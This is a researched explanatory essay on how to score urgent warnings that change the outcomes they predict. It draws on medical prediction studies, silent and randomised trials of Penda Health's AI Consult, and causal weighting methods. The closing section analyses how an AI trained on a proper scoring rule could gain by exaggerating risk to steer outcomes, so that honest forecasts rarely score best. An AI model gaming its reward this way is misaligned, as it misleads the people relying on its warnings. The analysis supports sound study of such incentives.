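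The official can learn somewhat more by asking the engineer to forecast the steps that would lead to a burst. Every winter, she can forecast the highest water level and the chance of a jammed floodgate, and the official can check the results. If she has regularly overestimated both, her 10% is probably too high as well. If she has been accurate, the official has more reason to listen to her, although nobody has yet tested her judgement of whether the wall would hold.

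## What does a score mean when the warning changed the outcome?

In most of the examples so far, the callers stayed at home whatever the nurse told them, so counting the harms showed how dangerous it was to do nothing. Real callers often go to hospital, where doctors treat them. The nurse's warning is then a performative forecast, one that changes the probability of the event it is about.

### Two advisers with 65 harms each

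Suppose an adviser gives urgent warnings to 1,000 people who each have a 20% risk of harm if they do nothing. The warning is heeded by 900 of them, and acting prevents three-quarters of the expected harms, so 45 of them come to harm instead of 180. Of the 100 who ignore it, 20 come to harm. A second adviser gives the same warning to 1,000 people who each have a 6.5% risk that nothing they do can reduce.

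| | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No-action risk | 20% | 6.5% |
| People who heed the warning | 900 | 900 |
| Harms if nobody had acted | 200 | 65 |
| Harms prevented | 135 | 0 |
| Harms recorded | 65 | 65 |

The second adviser sent 900 people to hospital unnecessarily. But a scorer who knows only the number of warnings and the number of harms can't tell the advisers apart.

In general, the recorded harm rate is

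r₀ × (1 − h × e),

where r₀ is the no-action risk, h is the share of people who act and e is the share of harms that acting prevents. For the first adviser this is 0.20 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.75) = 0.065. A no-action risk of 50% would give the same rate if h × e were 0.87, and so would any other risk above 6.5% with the right combination of the two. Raw outcomes therefore can't separate a useful warning from an exaggerated one.

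Scoring against recorded harms also penalises an adviser when people follow her advice. The first adviser's correct estimate of 20% gets an average Brier penalty of 0.079. She would have received 0.061 for saying 6.5%, an estimate far too low for anyone deciding whether to stay at home. If everyone had acted and treatment had prevented every harm, the record would show 1,000 false alarms.

A self-defeating forecast prompts people to prevent what it predicts, and much of medicine depends on such forecasts. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) gives the example of a person who tests positive for a BRCA mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer, and then has both breasts removed. If the cancer never develops, hardly anyone would conclude that the test was wrong.

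It is easier to mistake a prevented outcome for a forecasting error when the treatment is routine. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure does not fall, and a later evaluation finds that the model overestimated the risk. The hospital might then stop using a model that was helping its patients.

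Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often clinicians follow a model's advice, because if they usually do, apparent inaccuracy may be a sign of success. However, 90% of people also heeded the second adviser. High adherence shows that the warnings had a chance to prevent harm, but the scorer still needs to know whether acting on them helped.

### Warnings that confirm themselves

Like a triage level, a warning can lead to the event that seems to confirm it. If doctors would admit 100 of 1,000 patients on their symptoms alone, but 300 when each file is marked "urgent", a scorer who uses admission as the outcome will count 300 correct warnings, although the label caused 200 of those admissions. Tests can have a similar effect, because a doctor who orders more scans will find more abnormalities, including some that would never have troubled the patient.

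The most serious cases involve withdrawing care. Mertens imagines two coma patients, Avery and Blake. Doctors predict a poor outcome for both, withdraw life support, and both die. Avery would have died anyway, but Blake would have recovered. Their files look the same, so the doctors never learn that they were wrong about Blake or right about Avery. They would notice a mistake only in an unusual case, such as a patient who kept breathing after they removed the ventilator.

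Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many patients might have been like Blake. They studied 2,391 people who were unresponsive after resuscitation at a single centre. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Doctors may have limited treatment before some of the deaths from organ failure or another arrest. Three or four experts reviewed each of the 1,431 deaths and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

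In 913 cases (64%), at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in 227 cases (16%) all of them did. At least one expert put it at 10% or more in 203 cases, and all of them did in 18. These are experts' estimates, so they can't show how many of the patients would have lived. The median estimate was below 1%, and the experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Even so, a researcher who counted all 1,431 deaths as correct predictions would be assuming that the predictions were correct instead of testing them.

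Some evidence also suggests that such mistakes are uncommon. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes patients whose doctors continued life support despite a poor prognosis. None made an unexpected late recovery, so the researchers think their predictions were probably not self-fulfilling. However, these patients may have differed from those whose treatment stopped, and the group was too small to rule out occasional recoveries.

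A computer model can make the problem worse if it learns from outcomes it helped to produce. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients go without it and die. After retraining on their deaths, the model puts the chance of survival at 0%. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. That would slow the cycle, but if the hospital applied its rule strictly, the model would have few other transplant patients to learn from.

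### A model that looks better because patients do worse

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a harmful model can become more accurate. They use the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients.

In their deliberately simple setting, patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, either receive a treatment or don't, and either have the predicted event or don't. The event may be good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack. Before they had the model, doctors treated everyone or no one. Now they treat only the group with the higher predicted chance of the event. The share of patients in each group stays the same.

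In the paper's main example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy and continues to treat the others. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who could benefit and still gives it to patients who don't.

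Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. If everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. If the second group doesn't receive it, only 20 of them survive. With just two groups, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of the dead who had fast-growing ones. Both shares are 60% when everyone is treated, so the AUC is 0.60. Withholding radiotherapy from the second group causes 20 more deaths, which raise the shares to 75% and 67% and the AUC to 0.71.

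Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations in which the AUC of harmful models rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. Good performance on past patients doesn't guarantee that using a model will help, either.

Because the old policy treated both groups alike, only one group's treatment changes when the model arrives. Any change in the AUC therefore shows whether that group's outcomes moved towards those of the other group or away from them. Whether this is good depends on what the model predicts and whom doctors treated before:

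| Predicted event | Whom doctors treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (treat those at high risk) | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Bad (treat those at high risk) | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Good (treat those with good prospects) | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Good (treat those with good prospects) | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the last row. Urgent warnings usually belong in the first, where a falling AUC is a good sign. The discerning nurse had 200 callers with a 20% risk and 800 with a 1.25% risk. When all of them stayed at home, her AUC was 0.82. If the 200 go to hospital and treatment prevents three-quarters of their harms, her AUC falls to 0.65. If treatment prevents 95%, it falls to 0.48, slightly worse than chance, because the callers she sent to hospital are now at lower risk than those she told to wait. If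 treatment had raised their risk to 30%, her AUC would have risen to 0.85.

The second row describes a service where everyone used to go to hospital and an adviser now keeps the low-risk callers at home. If staying home causes those callers more harm, the two groups' harm rates move closer together and the AUC falls, even though a fall in the first row meant success.

The table no longer works if some people in both groups were already going to hospital without advice, as is usually the case in practice. Suppose treatment prevents three-quarters of harms for everyone, and once the nurse starts giving advice, all 200 high-risk callers go in and the other 800 stay at home. If half of each group used to go, the number of harms falls from about 31 to 20. If 90% of each group used to go, it rises from about 16 to 20. The AUC falls from about 0.8 to 0.65 in both cases. Van Amsterdam and colleagues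 leave mixed policies like these to future work, and recommend the table only for checking models that hospitals adopted without a proper trial.

### Calibrated before and after

Calibration has a similar problem. When doctors start using a model, the event rate in each group changes by

(change in the share treated) × (effect of treatment on the event rate).

A model that was calibrated before it was used stays calibrated afterward only if its use changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment had no effect on the event. If 20% of the nurse's high-risk callers come to harm when they stay at home, and 20% still do when they go to hospital, then going to hospital didn't reduce the risk.

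Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This seems slightly too strong. Suppose the cancer centre had withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours instead. The treatment did nothing for them, so their survival wouldn't have changed and the model would have stayed calibrated, but they would have avoided the side effects. The proof also assumes there are only two groups. In a larger model, treatment might help some patients and hurt others with the same predicted risk, and the two effects could cancel out.

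Urgent warnings usually concern harm that the recommended action is meant to prevent. If most people heed the warnings and acting helps, an adviser's accurate forecasts of harm without action should be higher than the recorded harm rate. If the forecasts match that rate, either acting doesn't help or the forecasts are wrong.

### A forecast with no correct value

If we ask the adviser to predict what will happen, including the effect of her own warning, there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) defines a performative forecast as correct if it equals the probability that results from issuing it.

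In their simplified example, policymakers impose social distancing if a forecaster puts the probability of many Covid-19 cases above 50%, and do nothing otherwise. There will certainly be few cases with distancing and many without it. If the forecaster says 80%, policymakers act and the true probability becomes 0%. If she says 30%, they do nothing and it becomes 100%. Any probability she states will therefore be wrong, however much she knows.

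A single caller can create the same problem. Suppose she will go to hospital only if the nurse puts her risk above 10%, and that her risk is 20% at home and 5% if she goes. If the nurse gives any figure above 10%, the caller goes and her risk is 5%. If the nurse gives 10% or less, the caller stays at home and her risk is 20%, so no figure the nurse gives can be correct.

If people respond more gradually, a correct forecast can exist, but it may not help anyone decide. Suppose the risk of harm is 20% for callers who stay at home and 5% for those who go to hospital, and the share who go rises steadily with the stated risk, from none at 0% to all at 20%. A forecast of 11.4% is then correct, because 57% of callers go and 11.4% of all callers come to harm. But no caller faces a risk of 11.4%, whether they go or stay at home.

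Self-fulfilling forecasts can have more than one correct value. If doctors admit a patient whenever the stated chance of admission is above 50% and send the patient home otherwise, 0% and 100% are both correct. A perfect score would show only that the forecaster knew how doctors would respond.

### One probability for each action

Boeken and colleagues solve the problem by asking for a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each action people might take. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster says that many cases are certain without distancing and impossible with it. Policymakers choose distancing, few cases follow, and both statements remain correct. Climate scientists do something similar when they predict temperatures under different levels of pollution.

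For the caller, the conditional forecast is "20% if you wait, 5% if you act now". Both numbers can be correct whatever she decides, whereas the truth of "You are in danger" depends on what she does after hearing it. The forecast also gives her a reason to hurry, because waiting would add 15 percentage points to her risk. If the second adviser were honest, he would have to say "6.5% either way", which would give her no reason to act now.

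Boeken and colleagues note that some Covid-19 forecasters dealt with this problem by forecasting only a short way ahead, before new policies could have much effect. This won't usually work for urgent advice, because the recommended action is meant to change what happens within the forecast period.

If the record shows who acted, a scorer can compare each forecast with the outcomes of the group it applies to. Among the first adviser's 1,000 people, 45 of the 900 who acted came to harm (5%), as did 20 of the 100 who didn't (20%). Suppose the second adviser had also claimed "20% if you wait, 5% if you act now". About 58 of his 900 who acted and 6 or 7 of his 100 who waited would have come to harm. If his 20% were right, the chance of so few harms among those who waited would be less than one in a thousand.

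### When recording the action is not enough

A conditional forecast is reliable only if the warning affects the outcome solely through the recorded action. Suppose the nurse also phones the hospital, so doctors see the caller as soon as she arrives. Someone who went without a warning might wait two hours and face a 9% risk instead of 5%. The forecast "5% if you act now" would then hold only for people the nurse warned, even though both cases are recorded as "went to hospital". The scorer could solve this by also recording how soon treatment began.

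Conditioning on the action also requires that nothing outside the record influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose half the callers have a 30% risk of harm if they do nothing and half have a 10% risk, and they can judge their own symptoms better than the nurse can. After a mild warning, everyone stays at home and 20% come to harm. After a strong warning, the sicker half go to hospital, and 10% of those who stay at home come to harm. The correct probability of harm for those who stay at home depends on how strongly the nurse warned them, so conditioning on the action hasn't removed the effect of the forecast.

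Boeken and colleagues prove that if a forecaster knows only which factors influence which others, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when both of these routes are closed. A common cause is not a problem if the scorer can record it and the forecaster accounts for it. In this example, the nurse could give separate probabilities for callers with severe symptoms and callers with mild ones.

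Hidden differences can also make a useless warning look useful. Suppose going to hospital makes no difference, but the sickest 100 people are too weak to travel. They have a 20% risk and the other 900 have a 5% risk. The record will then show 20 harms among those who stayed and 45 among those who went, as it did for the first adviser.

When everyone takes the same action, the recorded outcomes can be used to test only the forecast for that action. Boeken and colleagues distinguish between a forecast's correctness for actions that people might take after it is made and its correctness for actions that nobody will take. If all 1,000 people had gone to hospital, the first adviser could have claimed "90% if you wait, 5% if you act now" and still matched the recorded outcomes. A scorer could catch the exaggeration only by estimating the risk of waiting from other evidence, such as what happened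 to similar people who received no warning.

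## How can the harm that would have happened without action be estimated?

The most direct evidence about the risk of waiting is what happens to people who ignore warnings. They aren't a fair sample of everyone who received a warning, because people who feel worse are more likely to act. A scorer can correct for this by weighting the cases. Otherwise the evidence has to come from recommendations that nobody saw, warnings withheld at random, or what people find when they do act.

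### Weighting the warnings that nobody heeded

Suppose an adviser gives 200 urgent warnings, half to people with severe symptoms and half to people with mild ones.

| | Severe | Mild | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| No-action risk | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Warnings ignored | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Harms among those who ignored them | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Of the 60 people who ignored the warning, 9 (15%) came to harm. This is lower than the true no-action risk of 25% because most people who stayed at home had mild symptoms.

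Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by weighting each ignored warning by one divided by its chance of being ignored. Only one in ten people with severe symptoms stayed at home, so each person who did counts as ten. Half of the people with mild symptoms stayed at home, so each of those who did counts as two. The 9 harms, 4 in people with severe symptoms and 5 in people with mild symptoms, then count as 4 × 10 + 5 × 2 = 50 harms among 200 people, or 25%.

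Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, apply the same weights to the Brier score. Their counterfactual Brier score estimates the average penalty that a set of forecasts would have received if everyone had followed one particular course, such as doing nothing. In the simplest case it is

(1/n) × Σ (y − q)²/g,

where q is the forecast, y is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it didn't, and g is the chance that someone with the same recorded characteristics would ignore the warning. The sum covers only the ignored warnings, but n is the number of all warnings.

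The weights can change which adviser looks better. Suppose one adviser puts everyone's risk at 15% and another at 25%. Over the 60 ignored warnings, the first has the lower penalty without weights (0.128 against 0.138), so the scorer would reward an adviser for understating the danger. With weights, the second has the lower penalty (0.188 against 0.198), and a third adviser who correctly says 40% for severe symptoms and 10% for mild ones does better still, at 0.165.

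Many people act on a warning only after a delay. A caller may stay at home for a day, feel worse, and go to hospital on the second day. Keogh and van Geloven count her as untreated until she leaves and then treat her record as ending there, which they call artificial censoring. Each remaining case gets a weight of one divided by its chance of having waited that long. If half of the callers with mild symptoms stay at home on the first day and 80% of those also stay on the second, the chance of waiting two days is 40%, and each caller still at home counts as 2.5 callers. The scorer multiplies this chance by the chance that the case is still on record, and uses the result in place of G in the earlier formula for lost cases.

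An estimate of the caller's chance of staying at home on the second day has to account for how she felt that morning as well as the record of her first phone call, because worsening pain both raises her risk and makes her more likely to leave.

Keogh and van Geloven tested the method on simulated patients, so they could also generate the outcomes that would have occurred if nobody had been treated. In one test, the forecasts overstated everyone's risk. The weighted score correctly showed that these forecasts were worse than giving every patient the average risk. The unweighted comparison, made on untreated patients, showed that they were better, so it would not have revealed the exaggeration.

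The method depends on four assumptions:

- Among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who ignored the warning would have had the same risk without action as those who heeded it. Statisticians call this conditional exchangeability.
- "Doing nothing" means the same for everyone. Someone who stays at home and takes aspirin may not show what would happen to someone who takes nothing.
- Everyone has some chance of ignoring the warning.
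- The scorer has estimated those chances correctly.

When the researchers deliberately broke some of the assumptions, the weighted measures became biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons they were still less biased than the unweighted ones.

If everyone follows the warning, there are no cases to weight, and the method becomes unreliable well before that point. Suppose only one of the 100 people with severe symptoms had stayed at home. That person would count as 100, so the estimated risk would be 55% if they came to harm and 5% if they didn't. Keogh and van Geloven advise using the method only for courses of action that a large enough group has followed.

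Missing reasons are a worse problem because the result can look normal. If the adviser's log didn't record severity, the scorer would see only that 60 of 200 people ignored the warning, give all of them the same weight, and get 15% again, with no way to detect the mistake from the log. Without assumptions about the 140 people who acted, the scorer could conclude only that the no-action risk was between 4.5%, if none of them would have come to harm without acting, and 74.5%, if all of them would have.

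Keogh and van Geloven also applied their method to 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list for a liver transplant between January 2014 and April 2019. Their model predicted each person's risk of dying or being removed from the list because of worsening health within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. After weighting, the observed risks were 0.98 and 1.06 times the predicted ones. Among people without a transplant, the model tended to understate low risks and overstate high ones.

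These figures suggest that transplants prevent a great deal of harm, but they don't show that anyone needed one immediately, because they compare a transplant now with no transplant ever. To test urgency, a scorer would also need to compare a transplant now with a delayed one, say three months later, using data from enough patients who had waited that long.

### Recommendations that nobody sees

In a silent trial, software runs on real cases and logs its recommendations, but the people making decisions don't see them. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* describes this as testing a model in its intended setting without affecting patient care. Because the recommendation is hidden, it can't prevent the harm it predicts or cause an admission that seems to confirm the prediction.

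Withholding a warning removes its effect, but people may still act on their own judgement. Suppose the same 200 people are hospital patients, and the software flags them without alerting anyone. Doctors notice 70 of the 100 severe cases on their own and treat them, which prevents three-quarters of the harms expected in that group. The log will contain 7 harms among those 70, 12 among the other 30 severe cases and 10 among the mild cases, for a total of 29, or 14.5% of all patients flagged.

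The right figure, 14.5% or 25%, depends on what kind of inaction the urgency claim assumes. The lower figure is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, because the hospital needs to know how many patients its doctors would otherwise miss. A caller deciding whether to stay at home needs the higher one. To estimate that higher figure, the scorer would have to weight the patients whom doctors left untreated, under the same assumptions as before.

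Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an AI tool called AI Consult partly in this way. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, to read the officers' notes during the visit and return a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

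*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the clinical officers to see the tool's signals. For the others, the tool ran silently and logged what it would have shown. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with at least one red signal unresolved. After Penda coached the clinical officers who could see the signals, their rate fell to 20%, while the rate in the silent group, whose officers could not see them, stayed at 40%. The silent group shows what would have happened without the warnings, at least for this measure. But the measure depends on the tool's own output, because a signal counted as resolved when the tool stopped returning red.

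Independent physicians, who didn't know about the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table shows how often they found an error, by the colour of the tool's final signal for that part of the visit.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

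For everything except tests, errors were more common when the colour was more alarming. This is some evidence that the signals were informative, but the physicians' ratings are expert labels, and two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). The table also combines visits where the clinical officer saw the signal with visits where nobody did.

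Penda designed the tool to show red when the notes lacked vital signs such as temperature and pulse. That omission can matter a great deal, but it doesn't mean the patient is in danger, so a red signal isn't quite a claim of urgency. To test urgency, a scorer would take the hidden signals that warned of a specific harm and count how often that harm followed within a fixed period.

Silent trials are inexpensive because they need only software and follow-up, but patients can come to harm that a visible warning might have prevented. In the silent group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after the tool had logged several red signals with recommendations to examine the heart and lungs more closely. Korom and colleagues judged that the death might have been preventable if the clinical officer had seen and followed them. One death isn't enough to estimate how often the tool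 would have saved someone. An infant in the other group also died after the tool logged red signals with recommendations for oxygen, and it is unclear whether anyone saw them.

The ethics committee did not require separate consent for the study, because the patients received the care they would have received anyway during a gradual rollout. That argument is good while nobody knows whether the warnings help, but it weakens as evidence builds that they do. Penda's staff had reviewed the red signals in the first month and found them generally sound, though they had no proof that patients did better. A silent trial of grave warnings should probably have someone who can disclose a warning in an emergency. The scorer can then treat the record of what happens without action as having ended early in those cases.

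A comparison can be contaminated even when the signals are hidden. One clinical officer who used the tool reported that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". The warnings can also change once people see them. Among clinical officers who could see the signals, the share of visits whose first signal was red fell from 45% to 35%, apparently because they learned to avoid common mistakes. A score from the silent period may therefore not describe the tool in use. Good discrimination after deployment doesn't rule out harm either, as van Amsterdam and colleagues showed.

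Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found great variation in the methods and measures used in these trials, and no clear guidelines for running them.

### Withholding or delaying warnings at random

A randomised trial assigns warnings at random. The people who receive a warning and those who don't should therefore be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so the scorer doesn't need to know why anyone would ignore a warning.

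A later trial of Penda's tool, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), focused on what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Physicians then decided whether the treatment had failed, for example because the patient had come back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or died. Neither the research assistants nor the physicians knew which clinical officers had been assigned the tool.

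Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment may have mattered because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it, while another had 24 without it and 329 with it. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit or harm than it is for a small benefit.

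Physicians rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans as better with AI Consult, so it did well by the expert label, but its effect on the outcome label remains unclear. This may be partly because clinical officers often didn't follow its advice. In a review of 1,000 red signals, experts judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinical officers had followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%.

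The trial tested whether giving people the tool helped, not whether its red signals were warranted. If, for example, 5% of patients with red signals came to harm when clinical officers saw the signals and 8% did when the signals were hidden, that would be evidence about the signals. But Penda switched the tool off in the comparison group, so there is no log of which of those patients would have triggered a red signal. Researchers might be able to reconstruct some of the missing signals by running the same model on that group's stored notes.

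A more precise design would be to log every warning and randomise, as each one is generated, whether to show it. Agweyu and colleagues rejected randomising individual patients because clinical officers couldn't alternate between working with and without the tool, and would carry over what they had learned. Randomising each warning suits advisers who deal with each person only once, such as telephone services.

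Some people will ignore a warning, and some will act without one. Suppose the risk of harm is 20% without action and 5% with it. If 70% of people who see a warning act, 9.5% of that group will come to harm. If 10% of people who don't see it act anyway, 18.5% of that group will. Seeing the warning therefore lowers the rate of harm by 9 percentage points and raises the rate of acting by 60. Dividing 0.09 by 0.60 gives 0.15, so acting reduces the risk by 15 percentage points. This method works only if the warning affects harm solely by making people act, and the estimate applies to people whose decision depended on the warning.

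The main practical drawback of trials is that they need many people. A simple trial needs about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harm from 2% to 1%, and about 23,500 in each group for a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%. Trials that randomise clinicians need more, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. In the Penda trial, only 31 patients died or went to hospital, and Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

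The harm to a permanent holdout group, which never receives the warnings, can also be calculated. Suppose a service gives urgent warnings to people who have a 20% risk, all of them act, and acting cuts the risk to 5%. The holdout group would then suffer 15 extra harms per 100 people. Estimating the no-action risk to within about 5 percentage points takes a holdout group of roughly 250 people, which means about 37 extra harms. That might be acceptable for a bank's server alerts, but it plainly isn't for heart attacks.

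Randomly withholding a warning is easier to justify when the risk is near the threshold for action. Suppose a plumber's night visit costs £500 extra and can avert £10,000 of damage, so the threshold is a 5% risk. If he withholds his warning about a pipe with a 6% risk of bursting, the householder loses £100 on average. At a 30% risk, the average loss is £2,500. If he has exaggerated and the true risk is 1%, withholding the warning saves the householder £400 on average. Cases near the threshold also show how high a risk must be before the adviser recommends action, which can't be learned from the average harm rate. The scorer can withhold warnings at different rates for different stated risks, because the weights needed to correct for this are known exactly.

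Withholding warnings is also easier to defend when there aren't enough people to answer them all, or when a service can introduce them only gradually. For serious harms, it requires real doubt about whether the warning helps, care for everyone that is no worse than usual, informed consent where possible and independent monitoring. Patients in the Penda trial gave written consent, and a safety board could recommend stopping the trial. The trial also excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment or referral at the start. That was clearly right, but it means the trial provides the least evidence about the most urgent patients.

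Delaying a warning at random does less harm than withholding it, and it also tests whether people need to act immediately. Suppose half of the recipients get the warning at once and half get it two hours later. If 5% of the first group and 6% of the second come to harm, the delay raises the risk by one percentage point. If the risk without action is 20%, acting is clearly worthwhile, but people who are warned two hours later still get nearly all of the benefit. Someone who would have to leave a small child alone to go immediately could reasonably wait for a babysitter.

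### Facts that action does not erase

Acting on a warning often reveals whether its factual basis was right. A surgeon who operates for a suspected clot finds out whether there is one, and removing it doesn't change that finding. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard an abnormal sound in an infant's heart and credited AI Consult with helping her catch it. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and prescribed medication.

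She said that without the referral, the child "would have just gone home." The specialist's finding supports the referral, but it doesn't show what would have happened at home or whether a referral a month later would have worked as well.

The no-action risk has two parts when the harm can come only from a particular condition:

r₀ = (chance that the condition is present) × (chance that it causes the harm within the window if nobody acts).

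An examination can show whether a caller has a dangerous condition, but not whether it would have caused harm if untreated. Suppose two advisers each estimate that a quarter of the callers they send to hospital have a blocked artery. The first thinks that 80% of these blockages, if untreated, would kill the caller or lead to intensive care within 72 hours, which makes the risk 20%. The second thinks that 8% would, which makes it 2%. If the threshold for saying "go now" is a 5% risk, only the first adviser should say it. If doctors find blockages in exactly a quarter of the callers, both advisers were right about how common blockages are, but the result doesn't show which of them was right about the harm.

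An intermediate fact can still show that a forecast was exaggerated. If doctors find blockages in only 3% of the callers, and nothing else could cause the harm, the first adviser's forecast of 20% cannot be right. For chest pain, the scorer would also have to count other dangerous causes, such as a torn aorta or a clot in the lung.

Doctors can examine only people who come in, so this evidence leaves out those who ignored the warning, the group used in the first example's estimate. Suppose half of the people with severe symptoms in that example have a clot, as do a fifth of those with mild symptoms. Of the 140 people who act, 55 have a clot, or 39%, compared with 35% of all 200. To correct for this, the scorer weights each person who acts by the inverse of their chance of heeding the warning, which is 0.9 for severe symptoms and 0.5 for mild ones. The 45 clots in the severe group then count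 as 45/0.9 = 50 and the 10 in the mild group as 10/0.5 = 20, which gives 70 in 200, or 35%.

Software makes this kind of check easier because engineers can patch a flaw and keep a copy of the old version. If they can break into the copy, the flaw is exploitable. That is stronger evidence than a severity rating, but it doesn't show whether or how soon attackers would have found the flaw. A security team could learn more, without putting customers at risk, by connecting an unpatched decoy to the internet and recording whether and when someone breaks in. But attackers may be less interested in an unknown server than in a bank, so the decoy could understate a bank's risk.

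### Which part of the claim each design tests

The table compares the designs on the three parts of an urgency claim. They differ most in whether they can show that speed mattered.

| Design | Harm within the window | If nobody acts | Whether speed mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting ignored warnings | Yes | Yes, if the record includes the reasons people ignored them | Only if enough people acted late |
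| Silent trial | Yes, under usual care | Only partly, because some people act anyway | No, but it shows how much earlier the warning came |
| Withholding at random | Yes | Yes, apart from people who act anyway | No |
| Delaying at random | Yes, for people warned late | No | Yes, for the delay tested |
| Intermediate fact | No | At most an upper limit | No |

*AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials and retrospective causal analysis before an expensive randomised trial. That order also makes sense for urgent warnings. If hardly any flagged patients in a silent trial come to harm even when doctors don't intervene, there is little reason to risk anyone's health in a trial that withholds warnings.

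Cheaper study designs provide the least evidence about the benefit of acting sooner. If software records its warnings without showing them to doctors, the log might show that it flagged a patient at noon and the doctors acted at three. Showing the warning could have saved three hours, but the log can't show how much the patient would have benefited. Neither Penda study measured the benefit of earlier warnings, because neither compared an immediate warning with a delayed one.

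For the gravest harms, nobody should delay a credible warning on purpose, so scorers have to use delays that happen anyway. People who call an ambulance on a busy night may wait an hour longer than equally ill people who call on a quiet one. If the busy night affects them only through that wait, the difference in their outcomes shows the effect of the extra hour. But the hospital is probably crowded on the same night, and slower treatment there would make the ambulance delay look more harmful than it was.

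## Would scoring give an AI system reason to state urgency honestly?

A developer can use a score as a reward by training a language model so that responses with good scores become more likely. When a forecast doesn't affect the outcome, a proper scoring rule seems well suited to this, because forecasters expect the best score if they report the probability they believe. An urgent warning is meant to affect the outcome, so that guarantee may not hold.

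### Steering towards outcomes that are easy to predict

A forecaster who can't influence the event can lower her expected Brier penalty only by reporting a probability closer to the one she believes. One who can influence it can also make the outcome more certain, which lowers p(1 − p), the part of the expected penalty that remains even when she reports honestly.

In this example, callers have a 20% risk of harm if they stay home and a 5% risk if they go to hospital. The share who go rises steadily with the risk the nurse states, from none at 0% to all at 30%. The table compares her only correct forecast with the one that scores best.

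| Stated risk | Share who go | Resulting risk | Uncertainty | Misreporting | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% | 44% | 13.3% | 0.116 | 0 | 0.116 |
| 22.5% | 75% | 8.75% | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.099 |

The second forecast is higher than even the risk of staying at home, but it scores better because it leads more people to go to hospital, where their outcomes are easier to predict. These callers benefit from the exaggeration, since going to hospital cuts their risk by 15 percentage points. But the incentive to exaggerate remains when the trip isn't worth making. If the risk were 2% at home and 0.5% in hospital, the nurse would get her best score by stating a risk of 4.1%.

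Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once she has made it. They prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, a dishonest forecast can score better than the only honest one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, an honest forecast between 0 and 100% almost never scores best.

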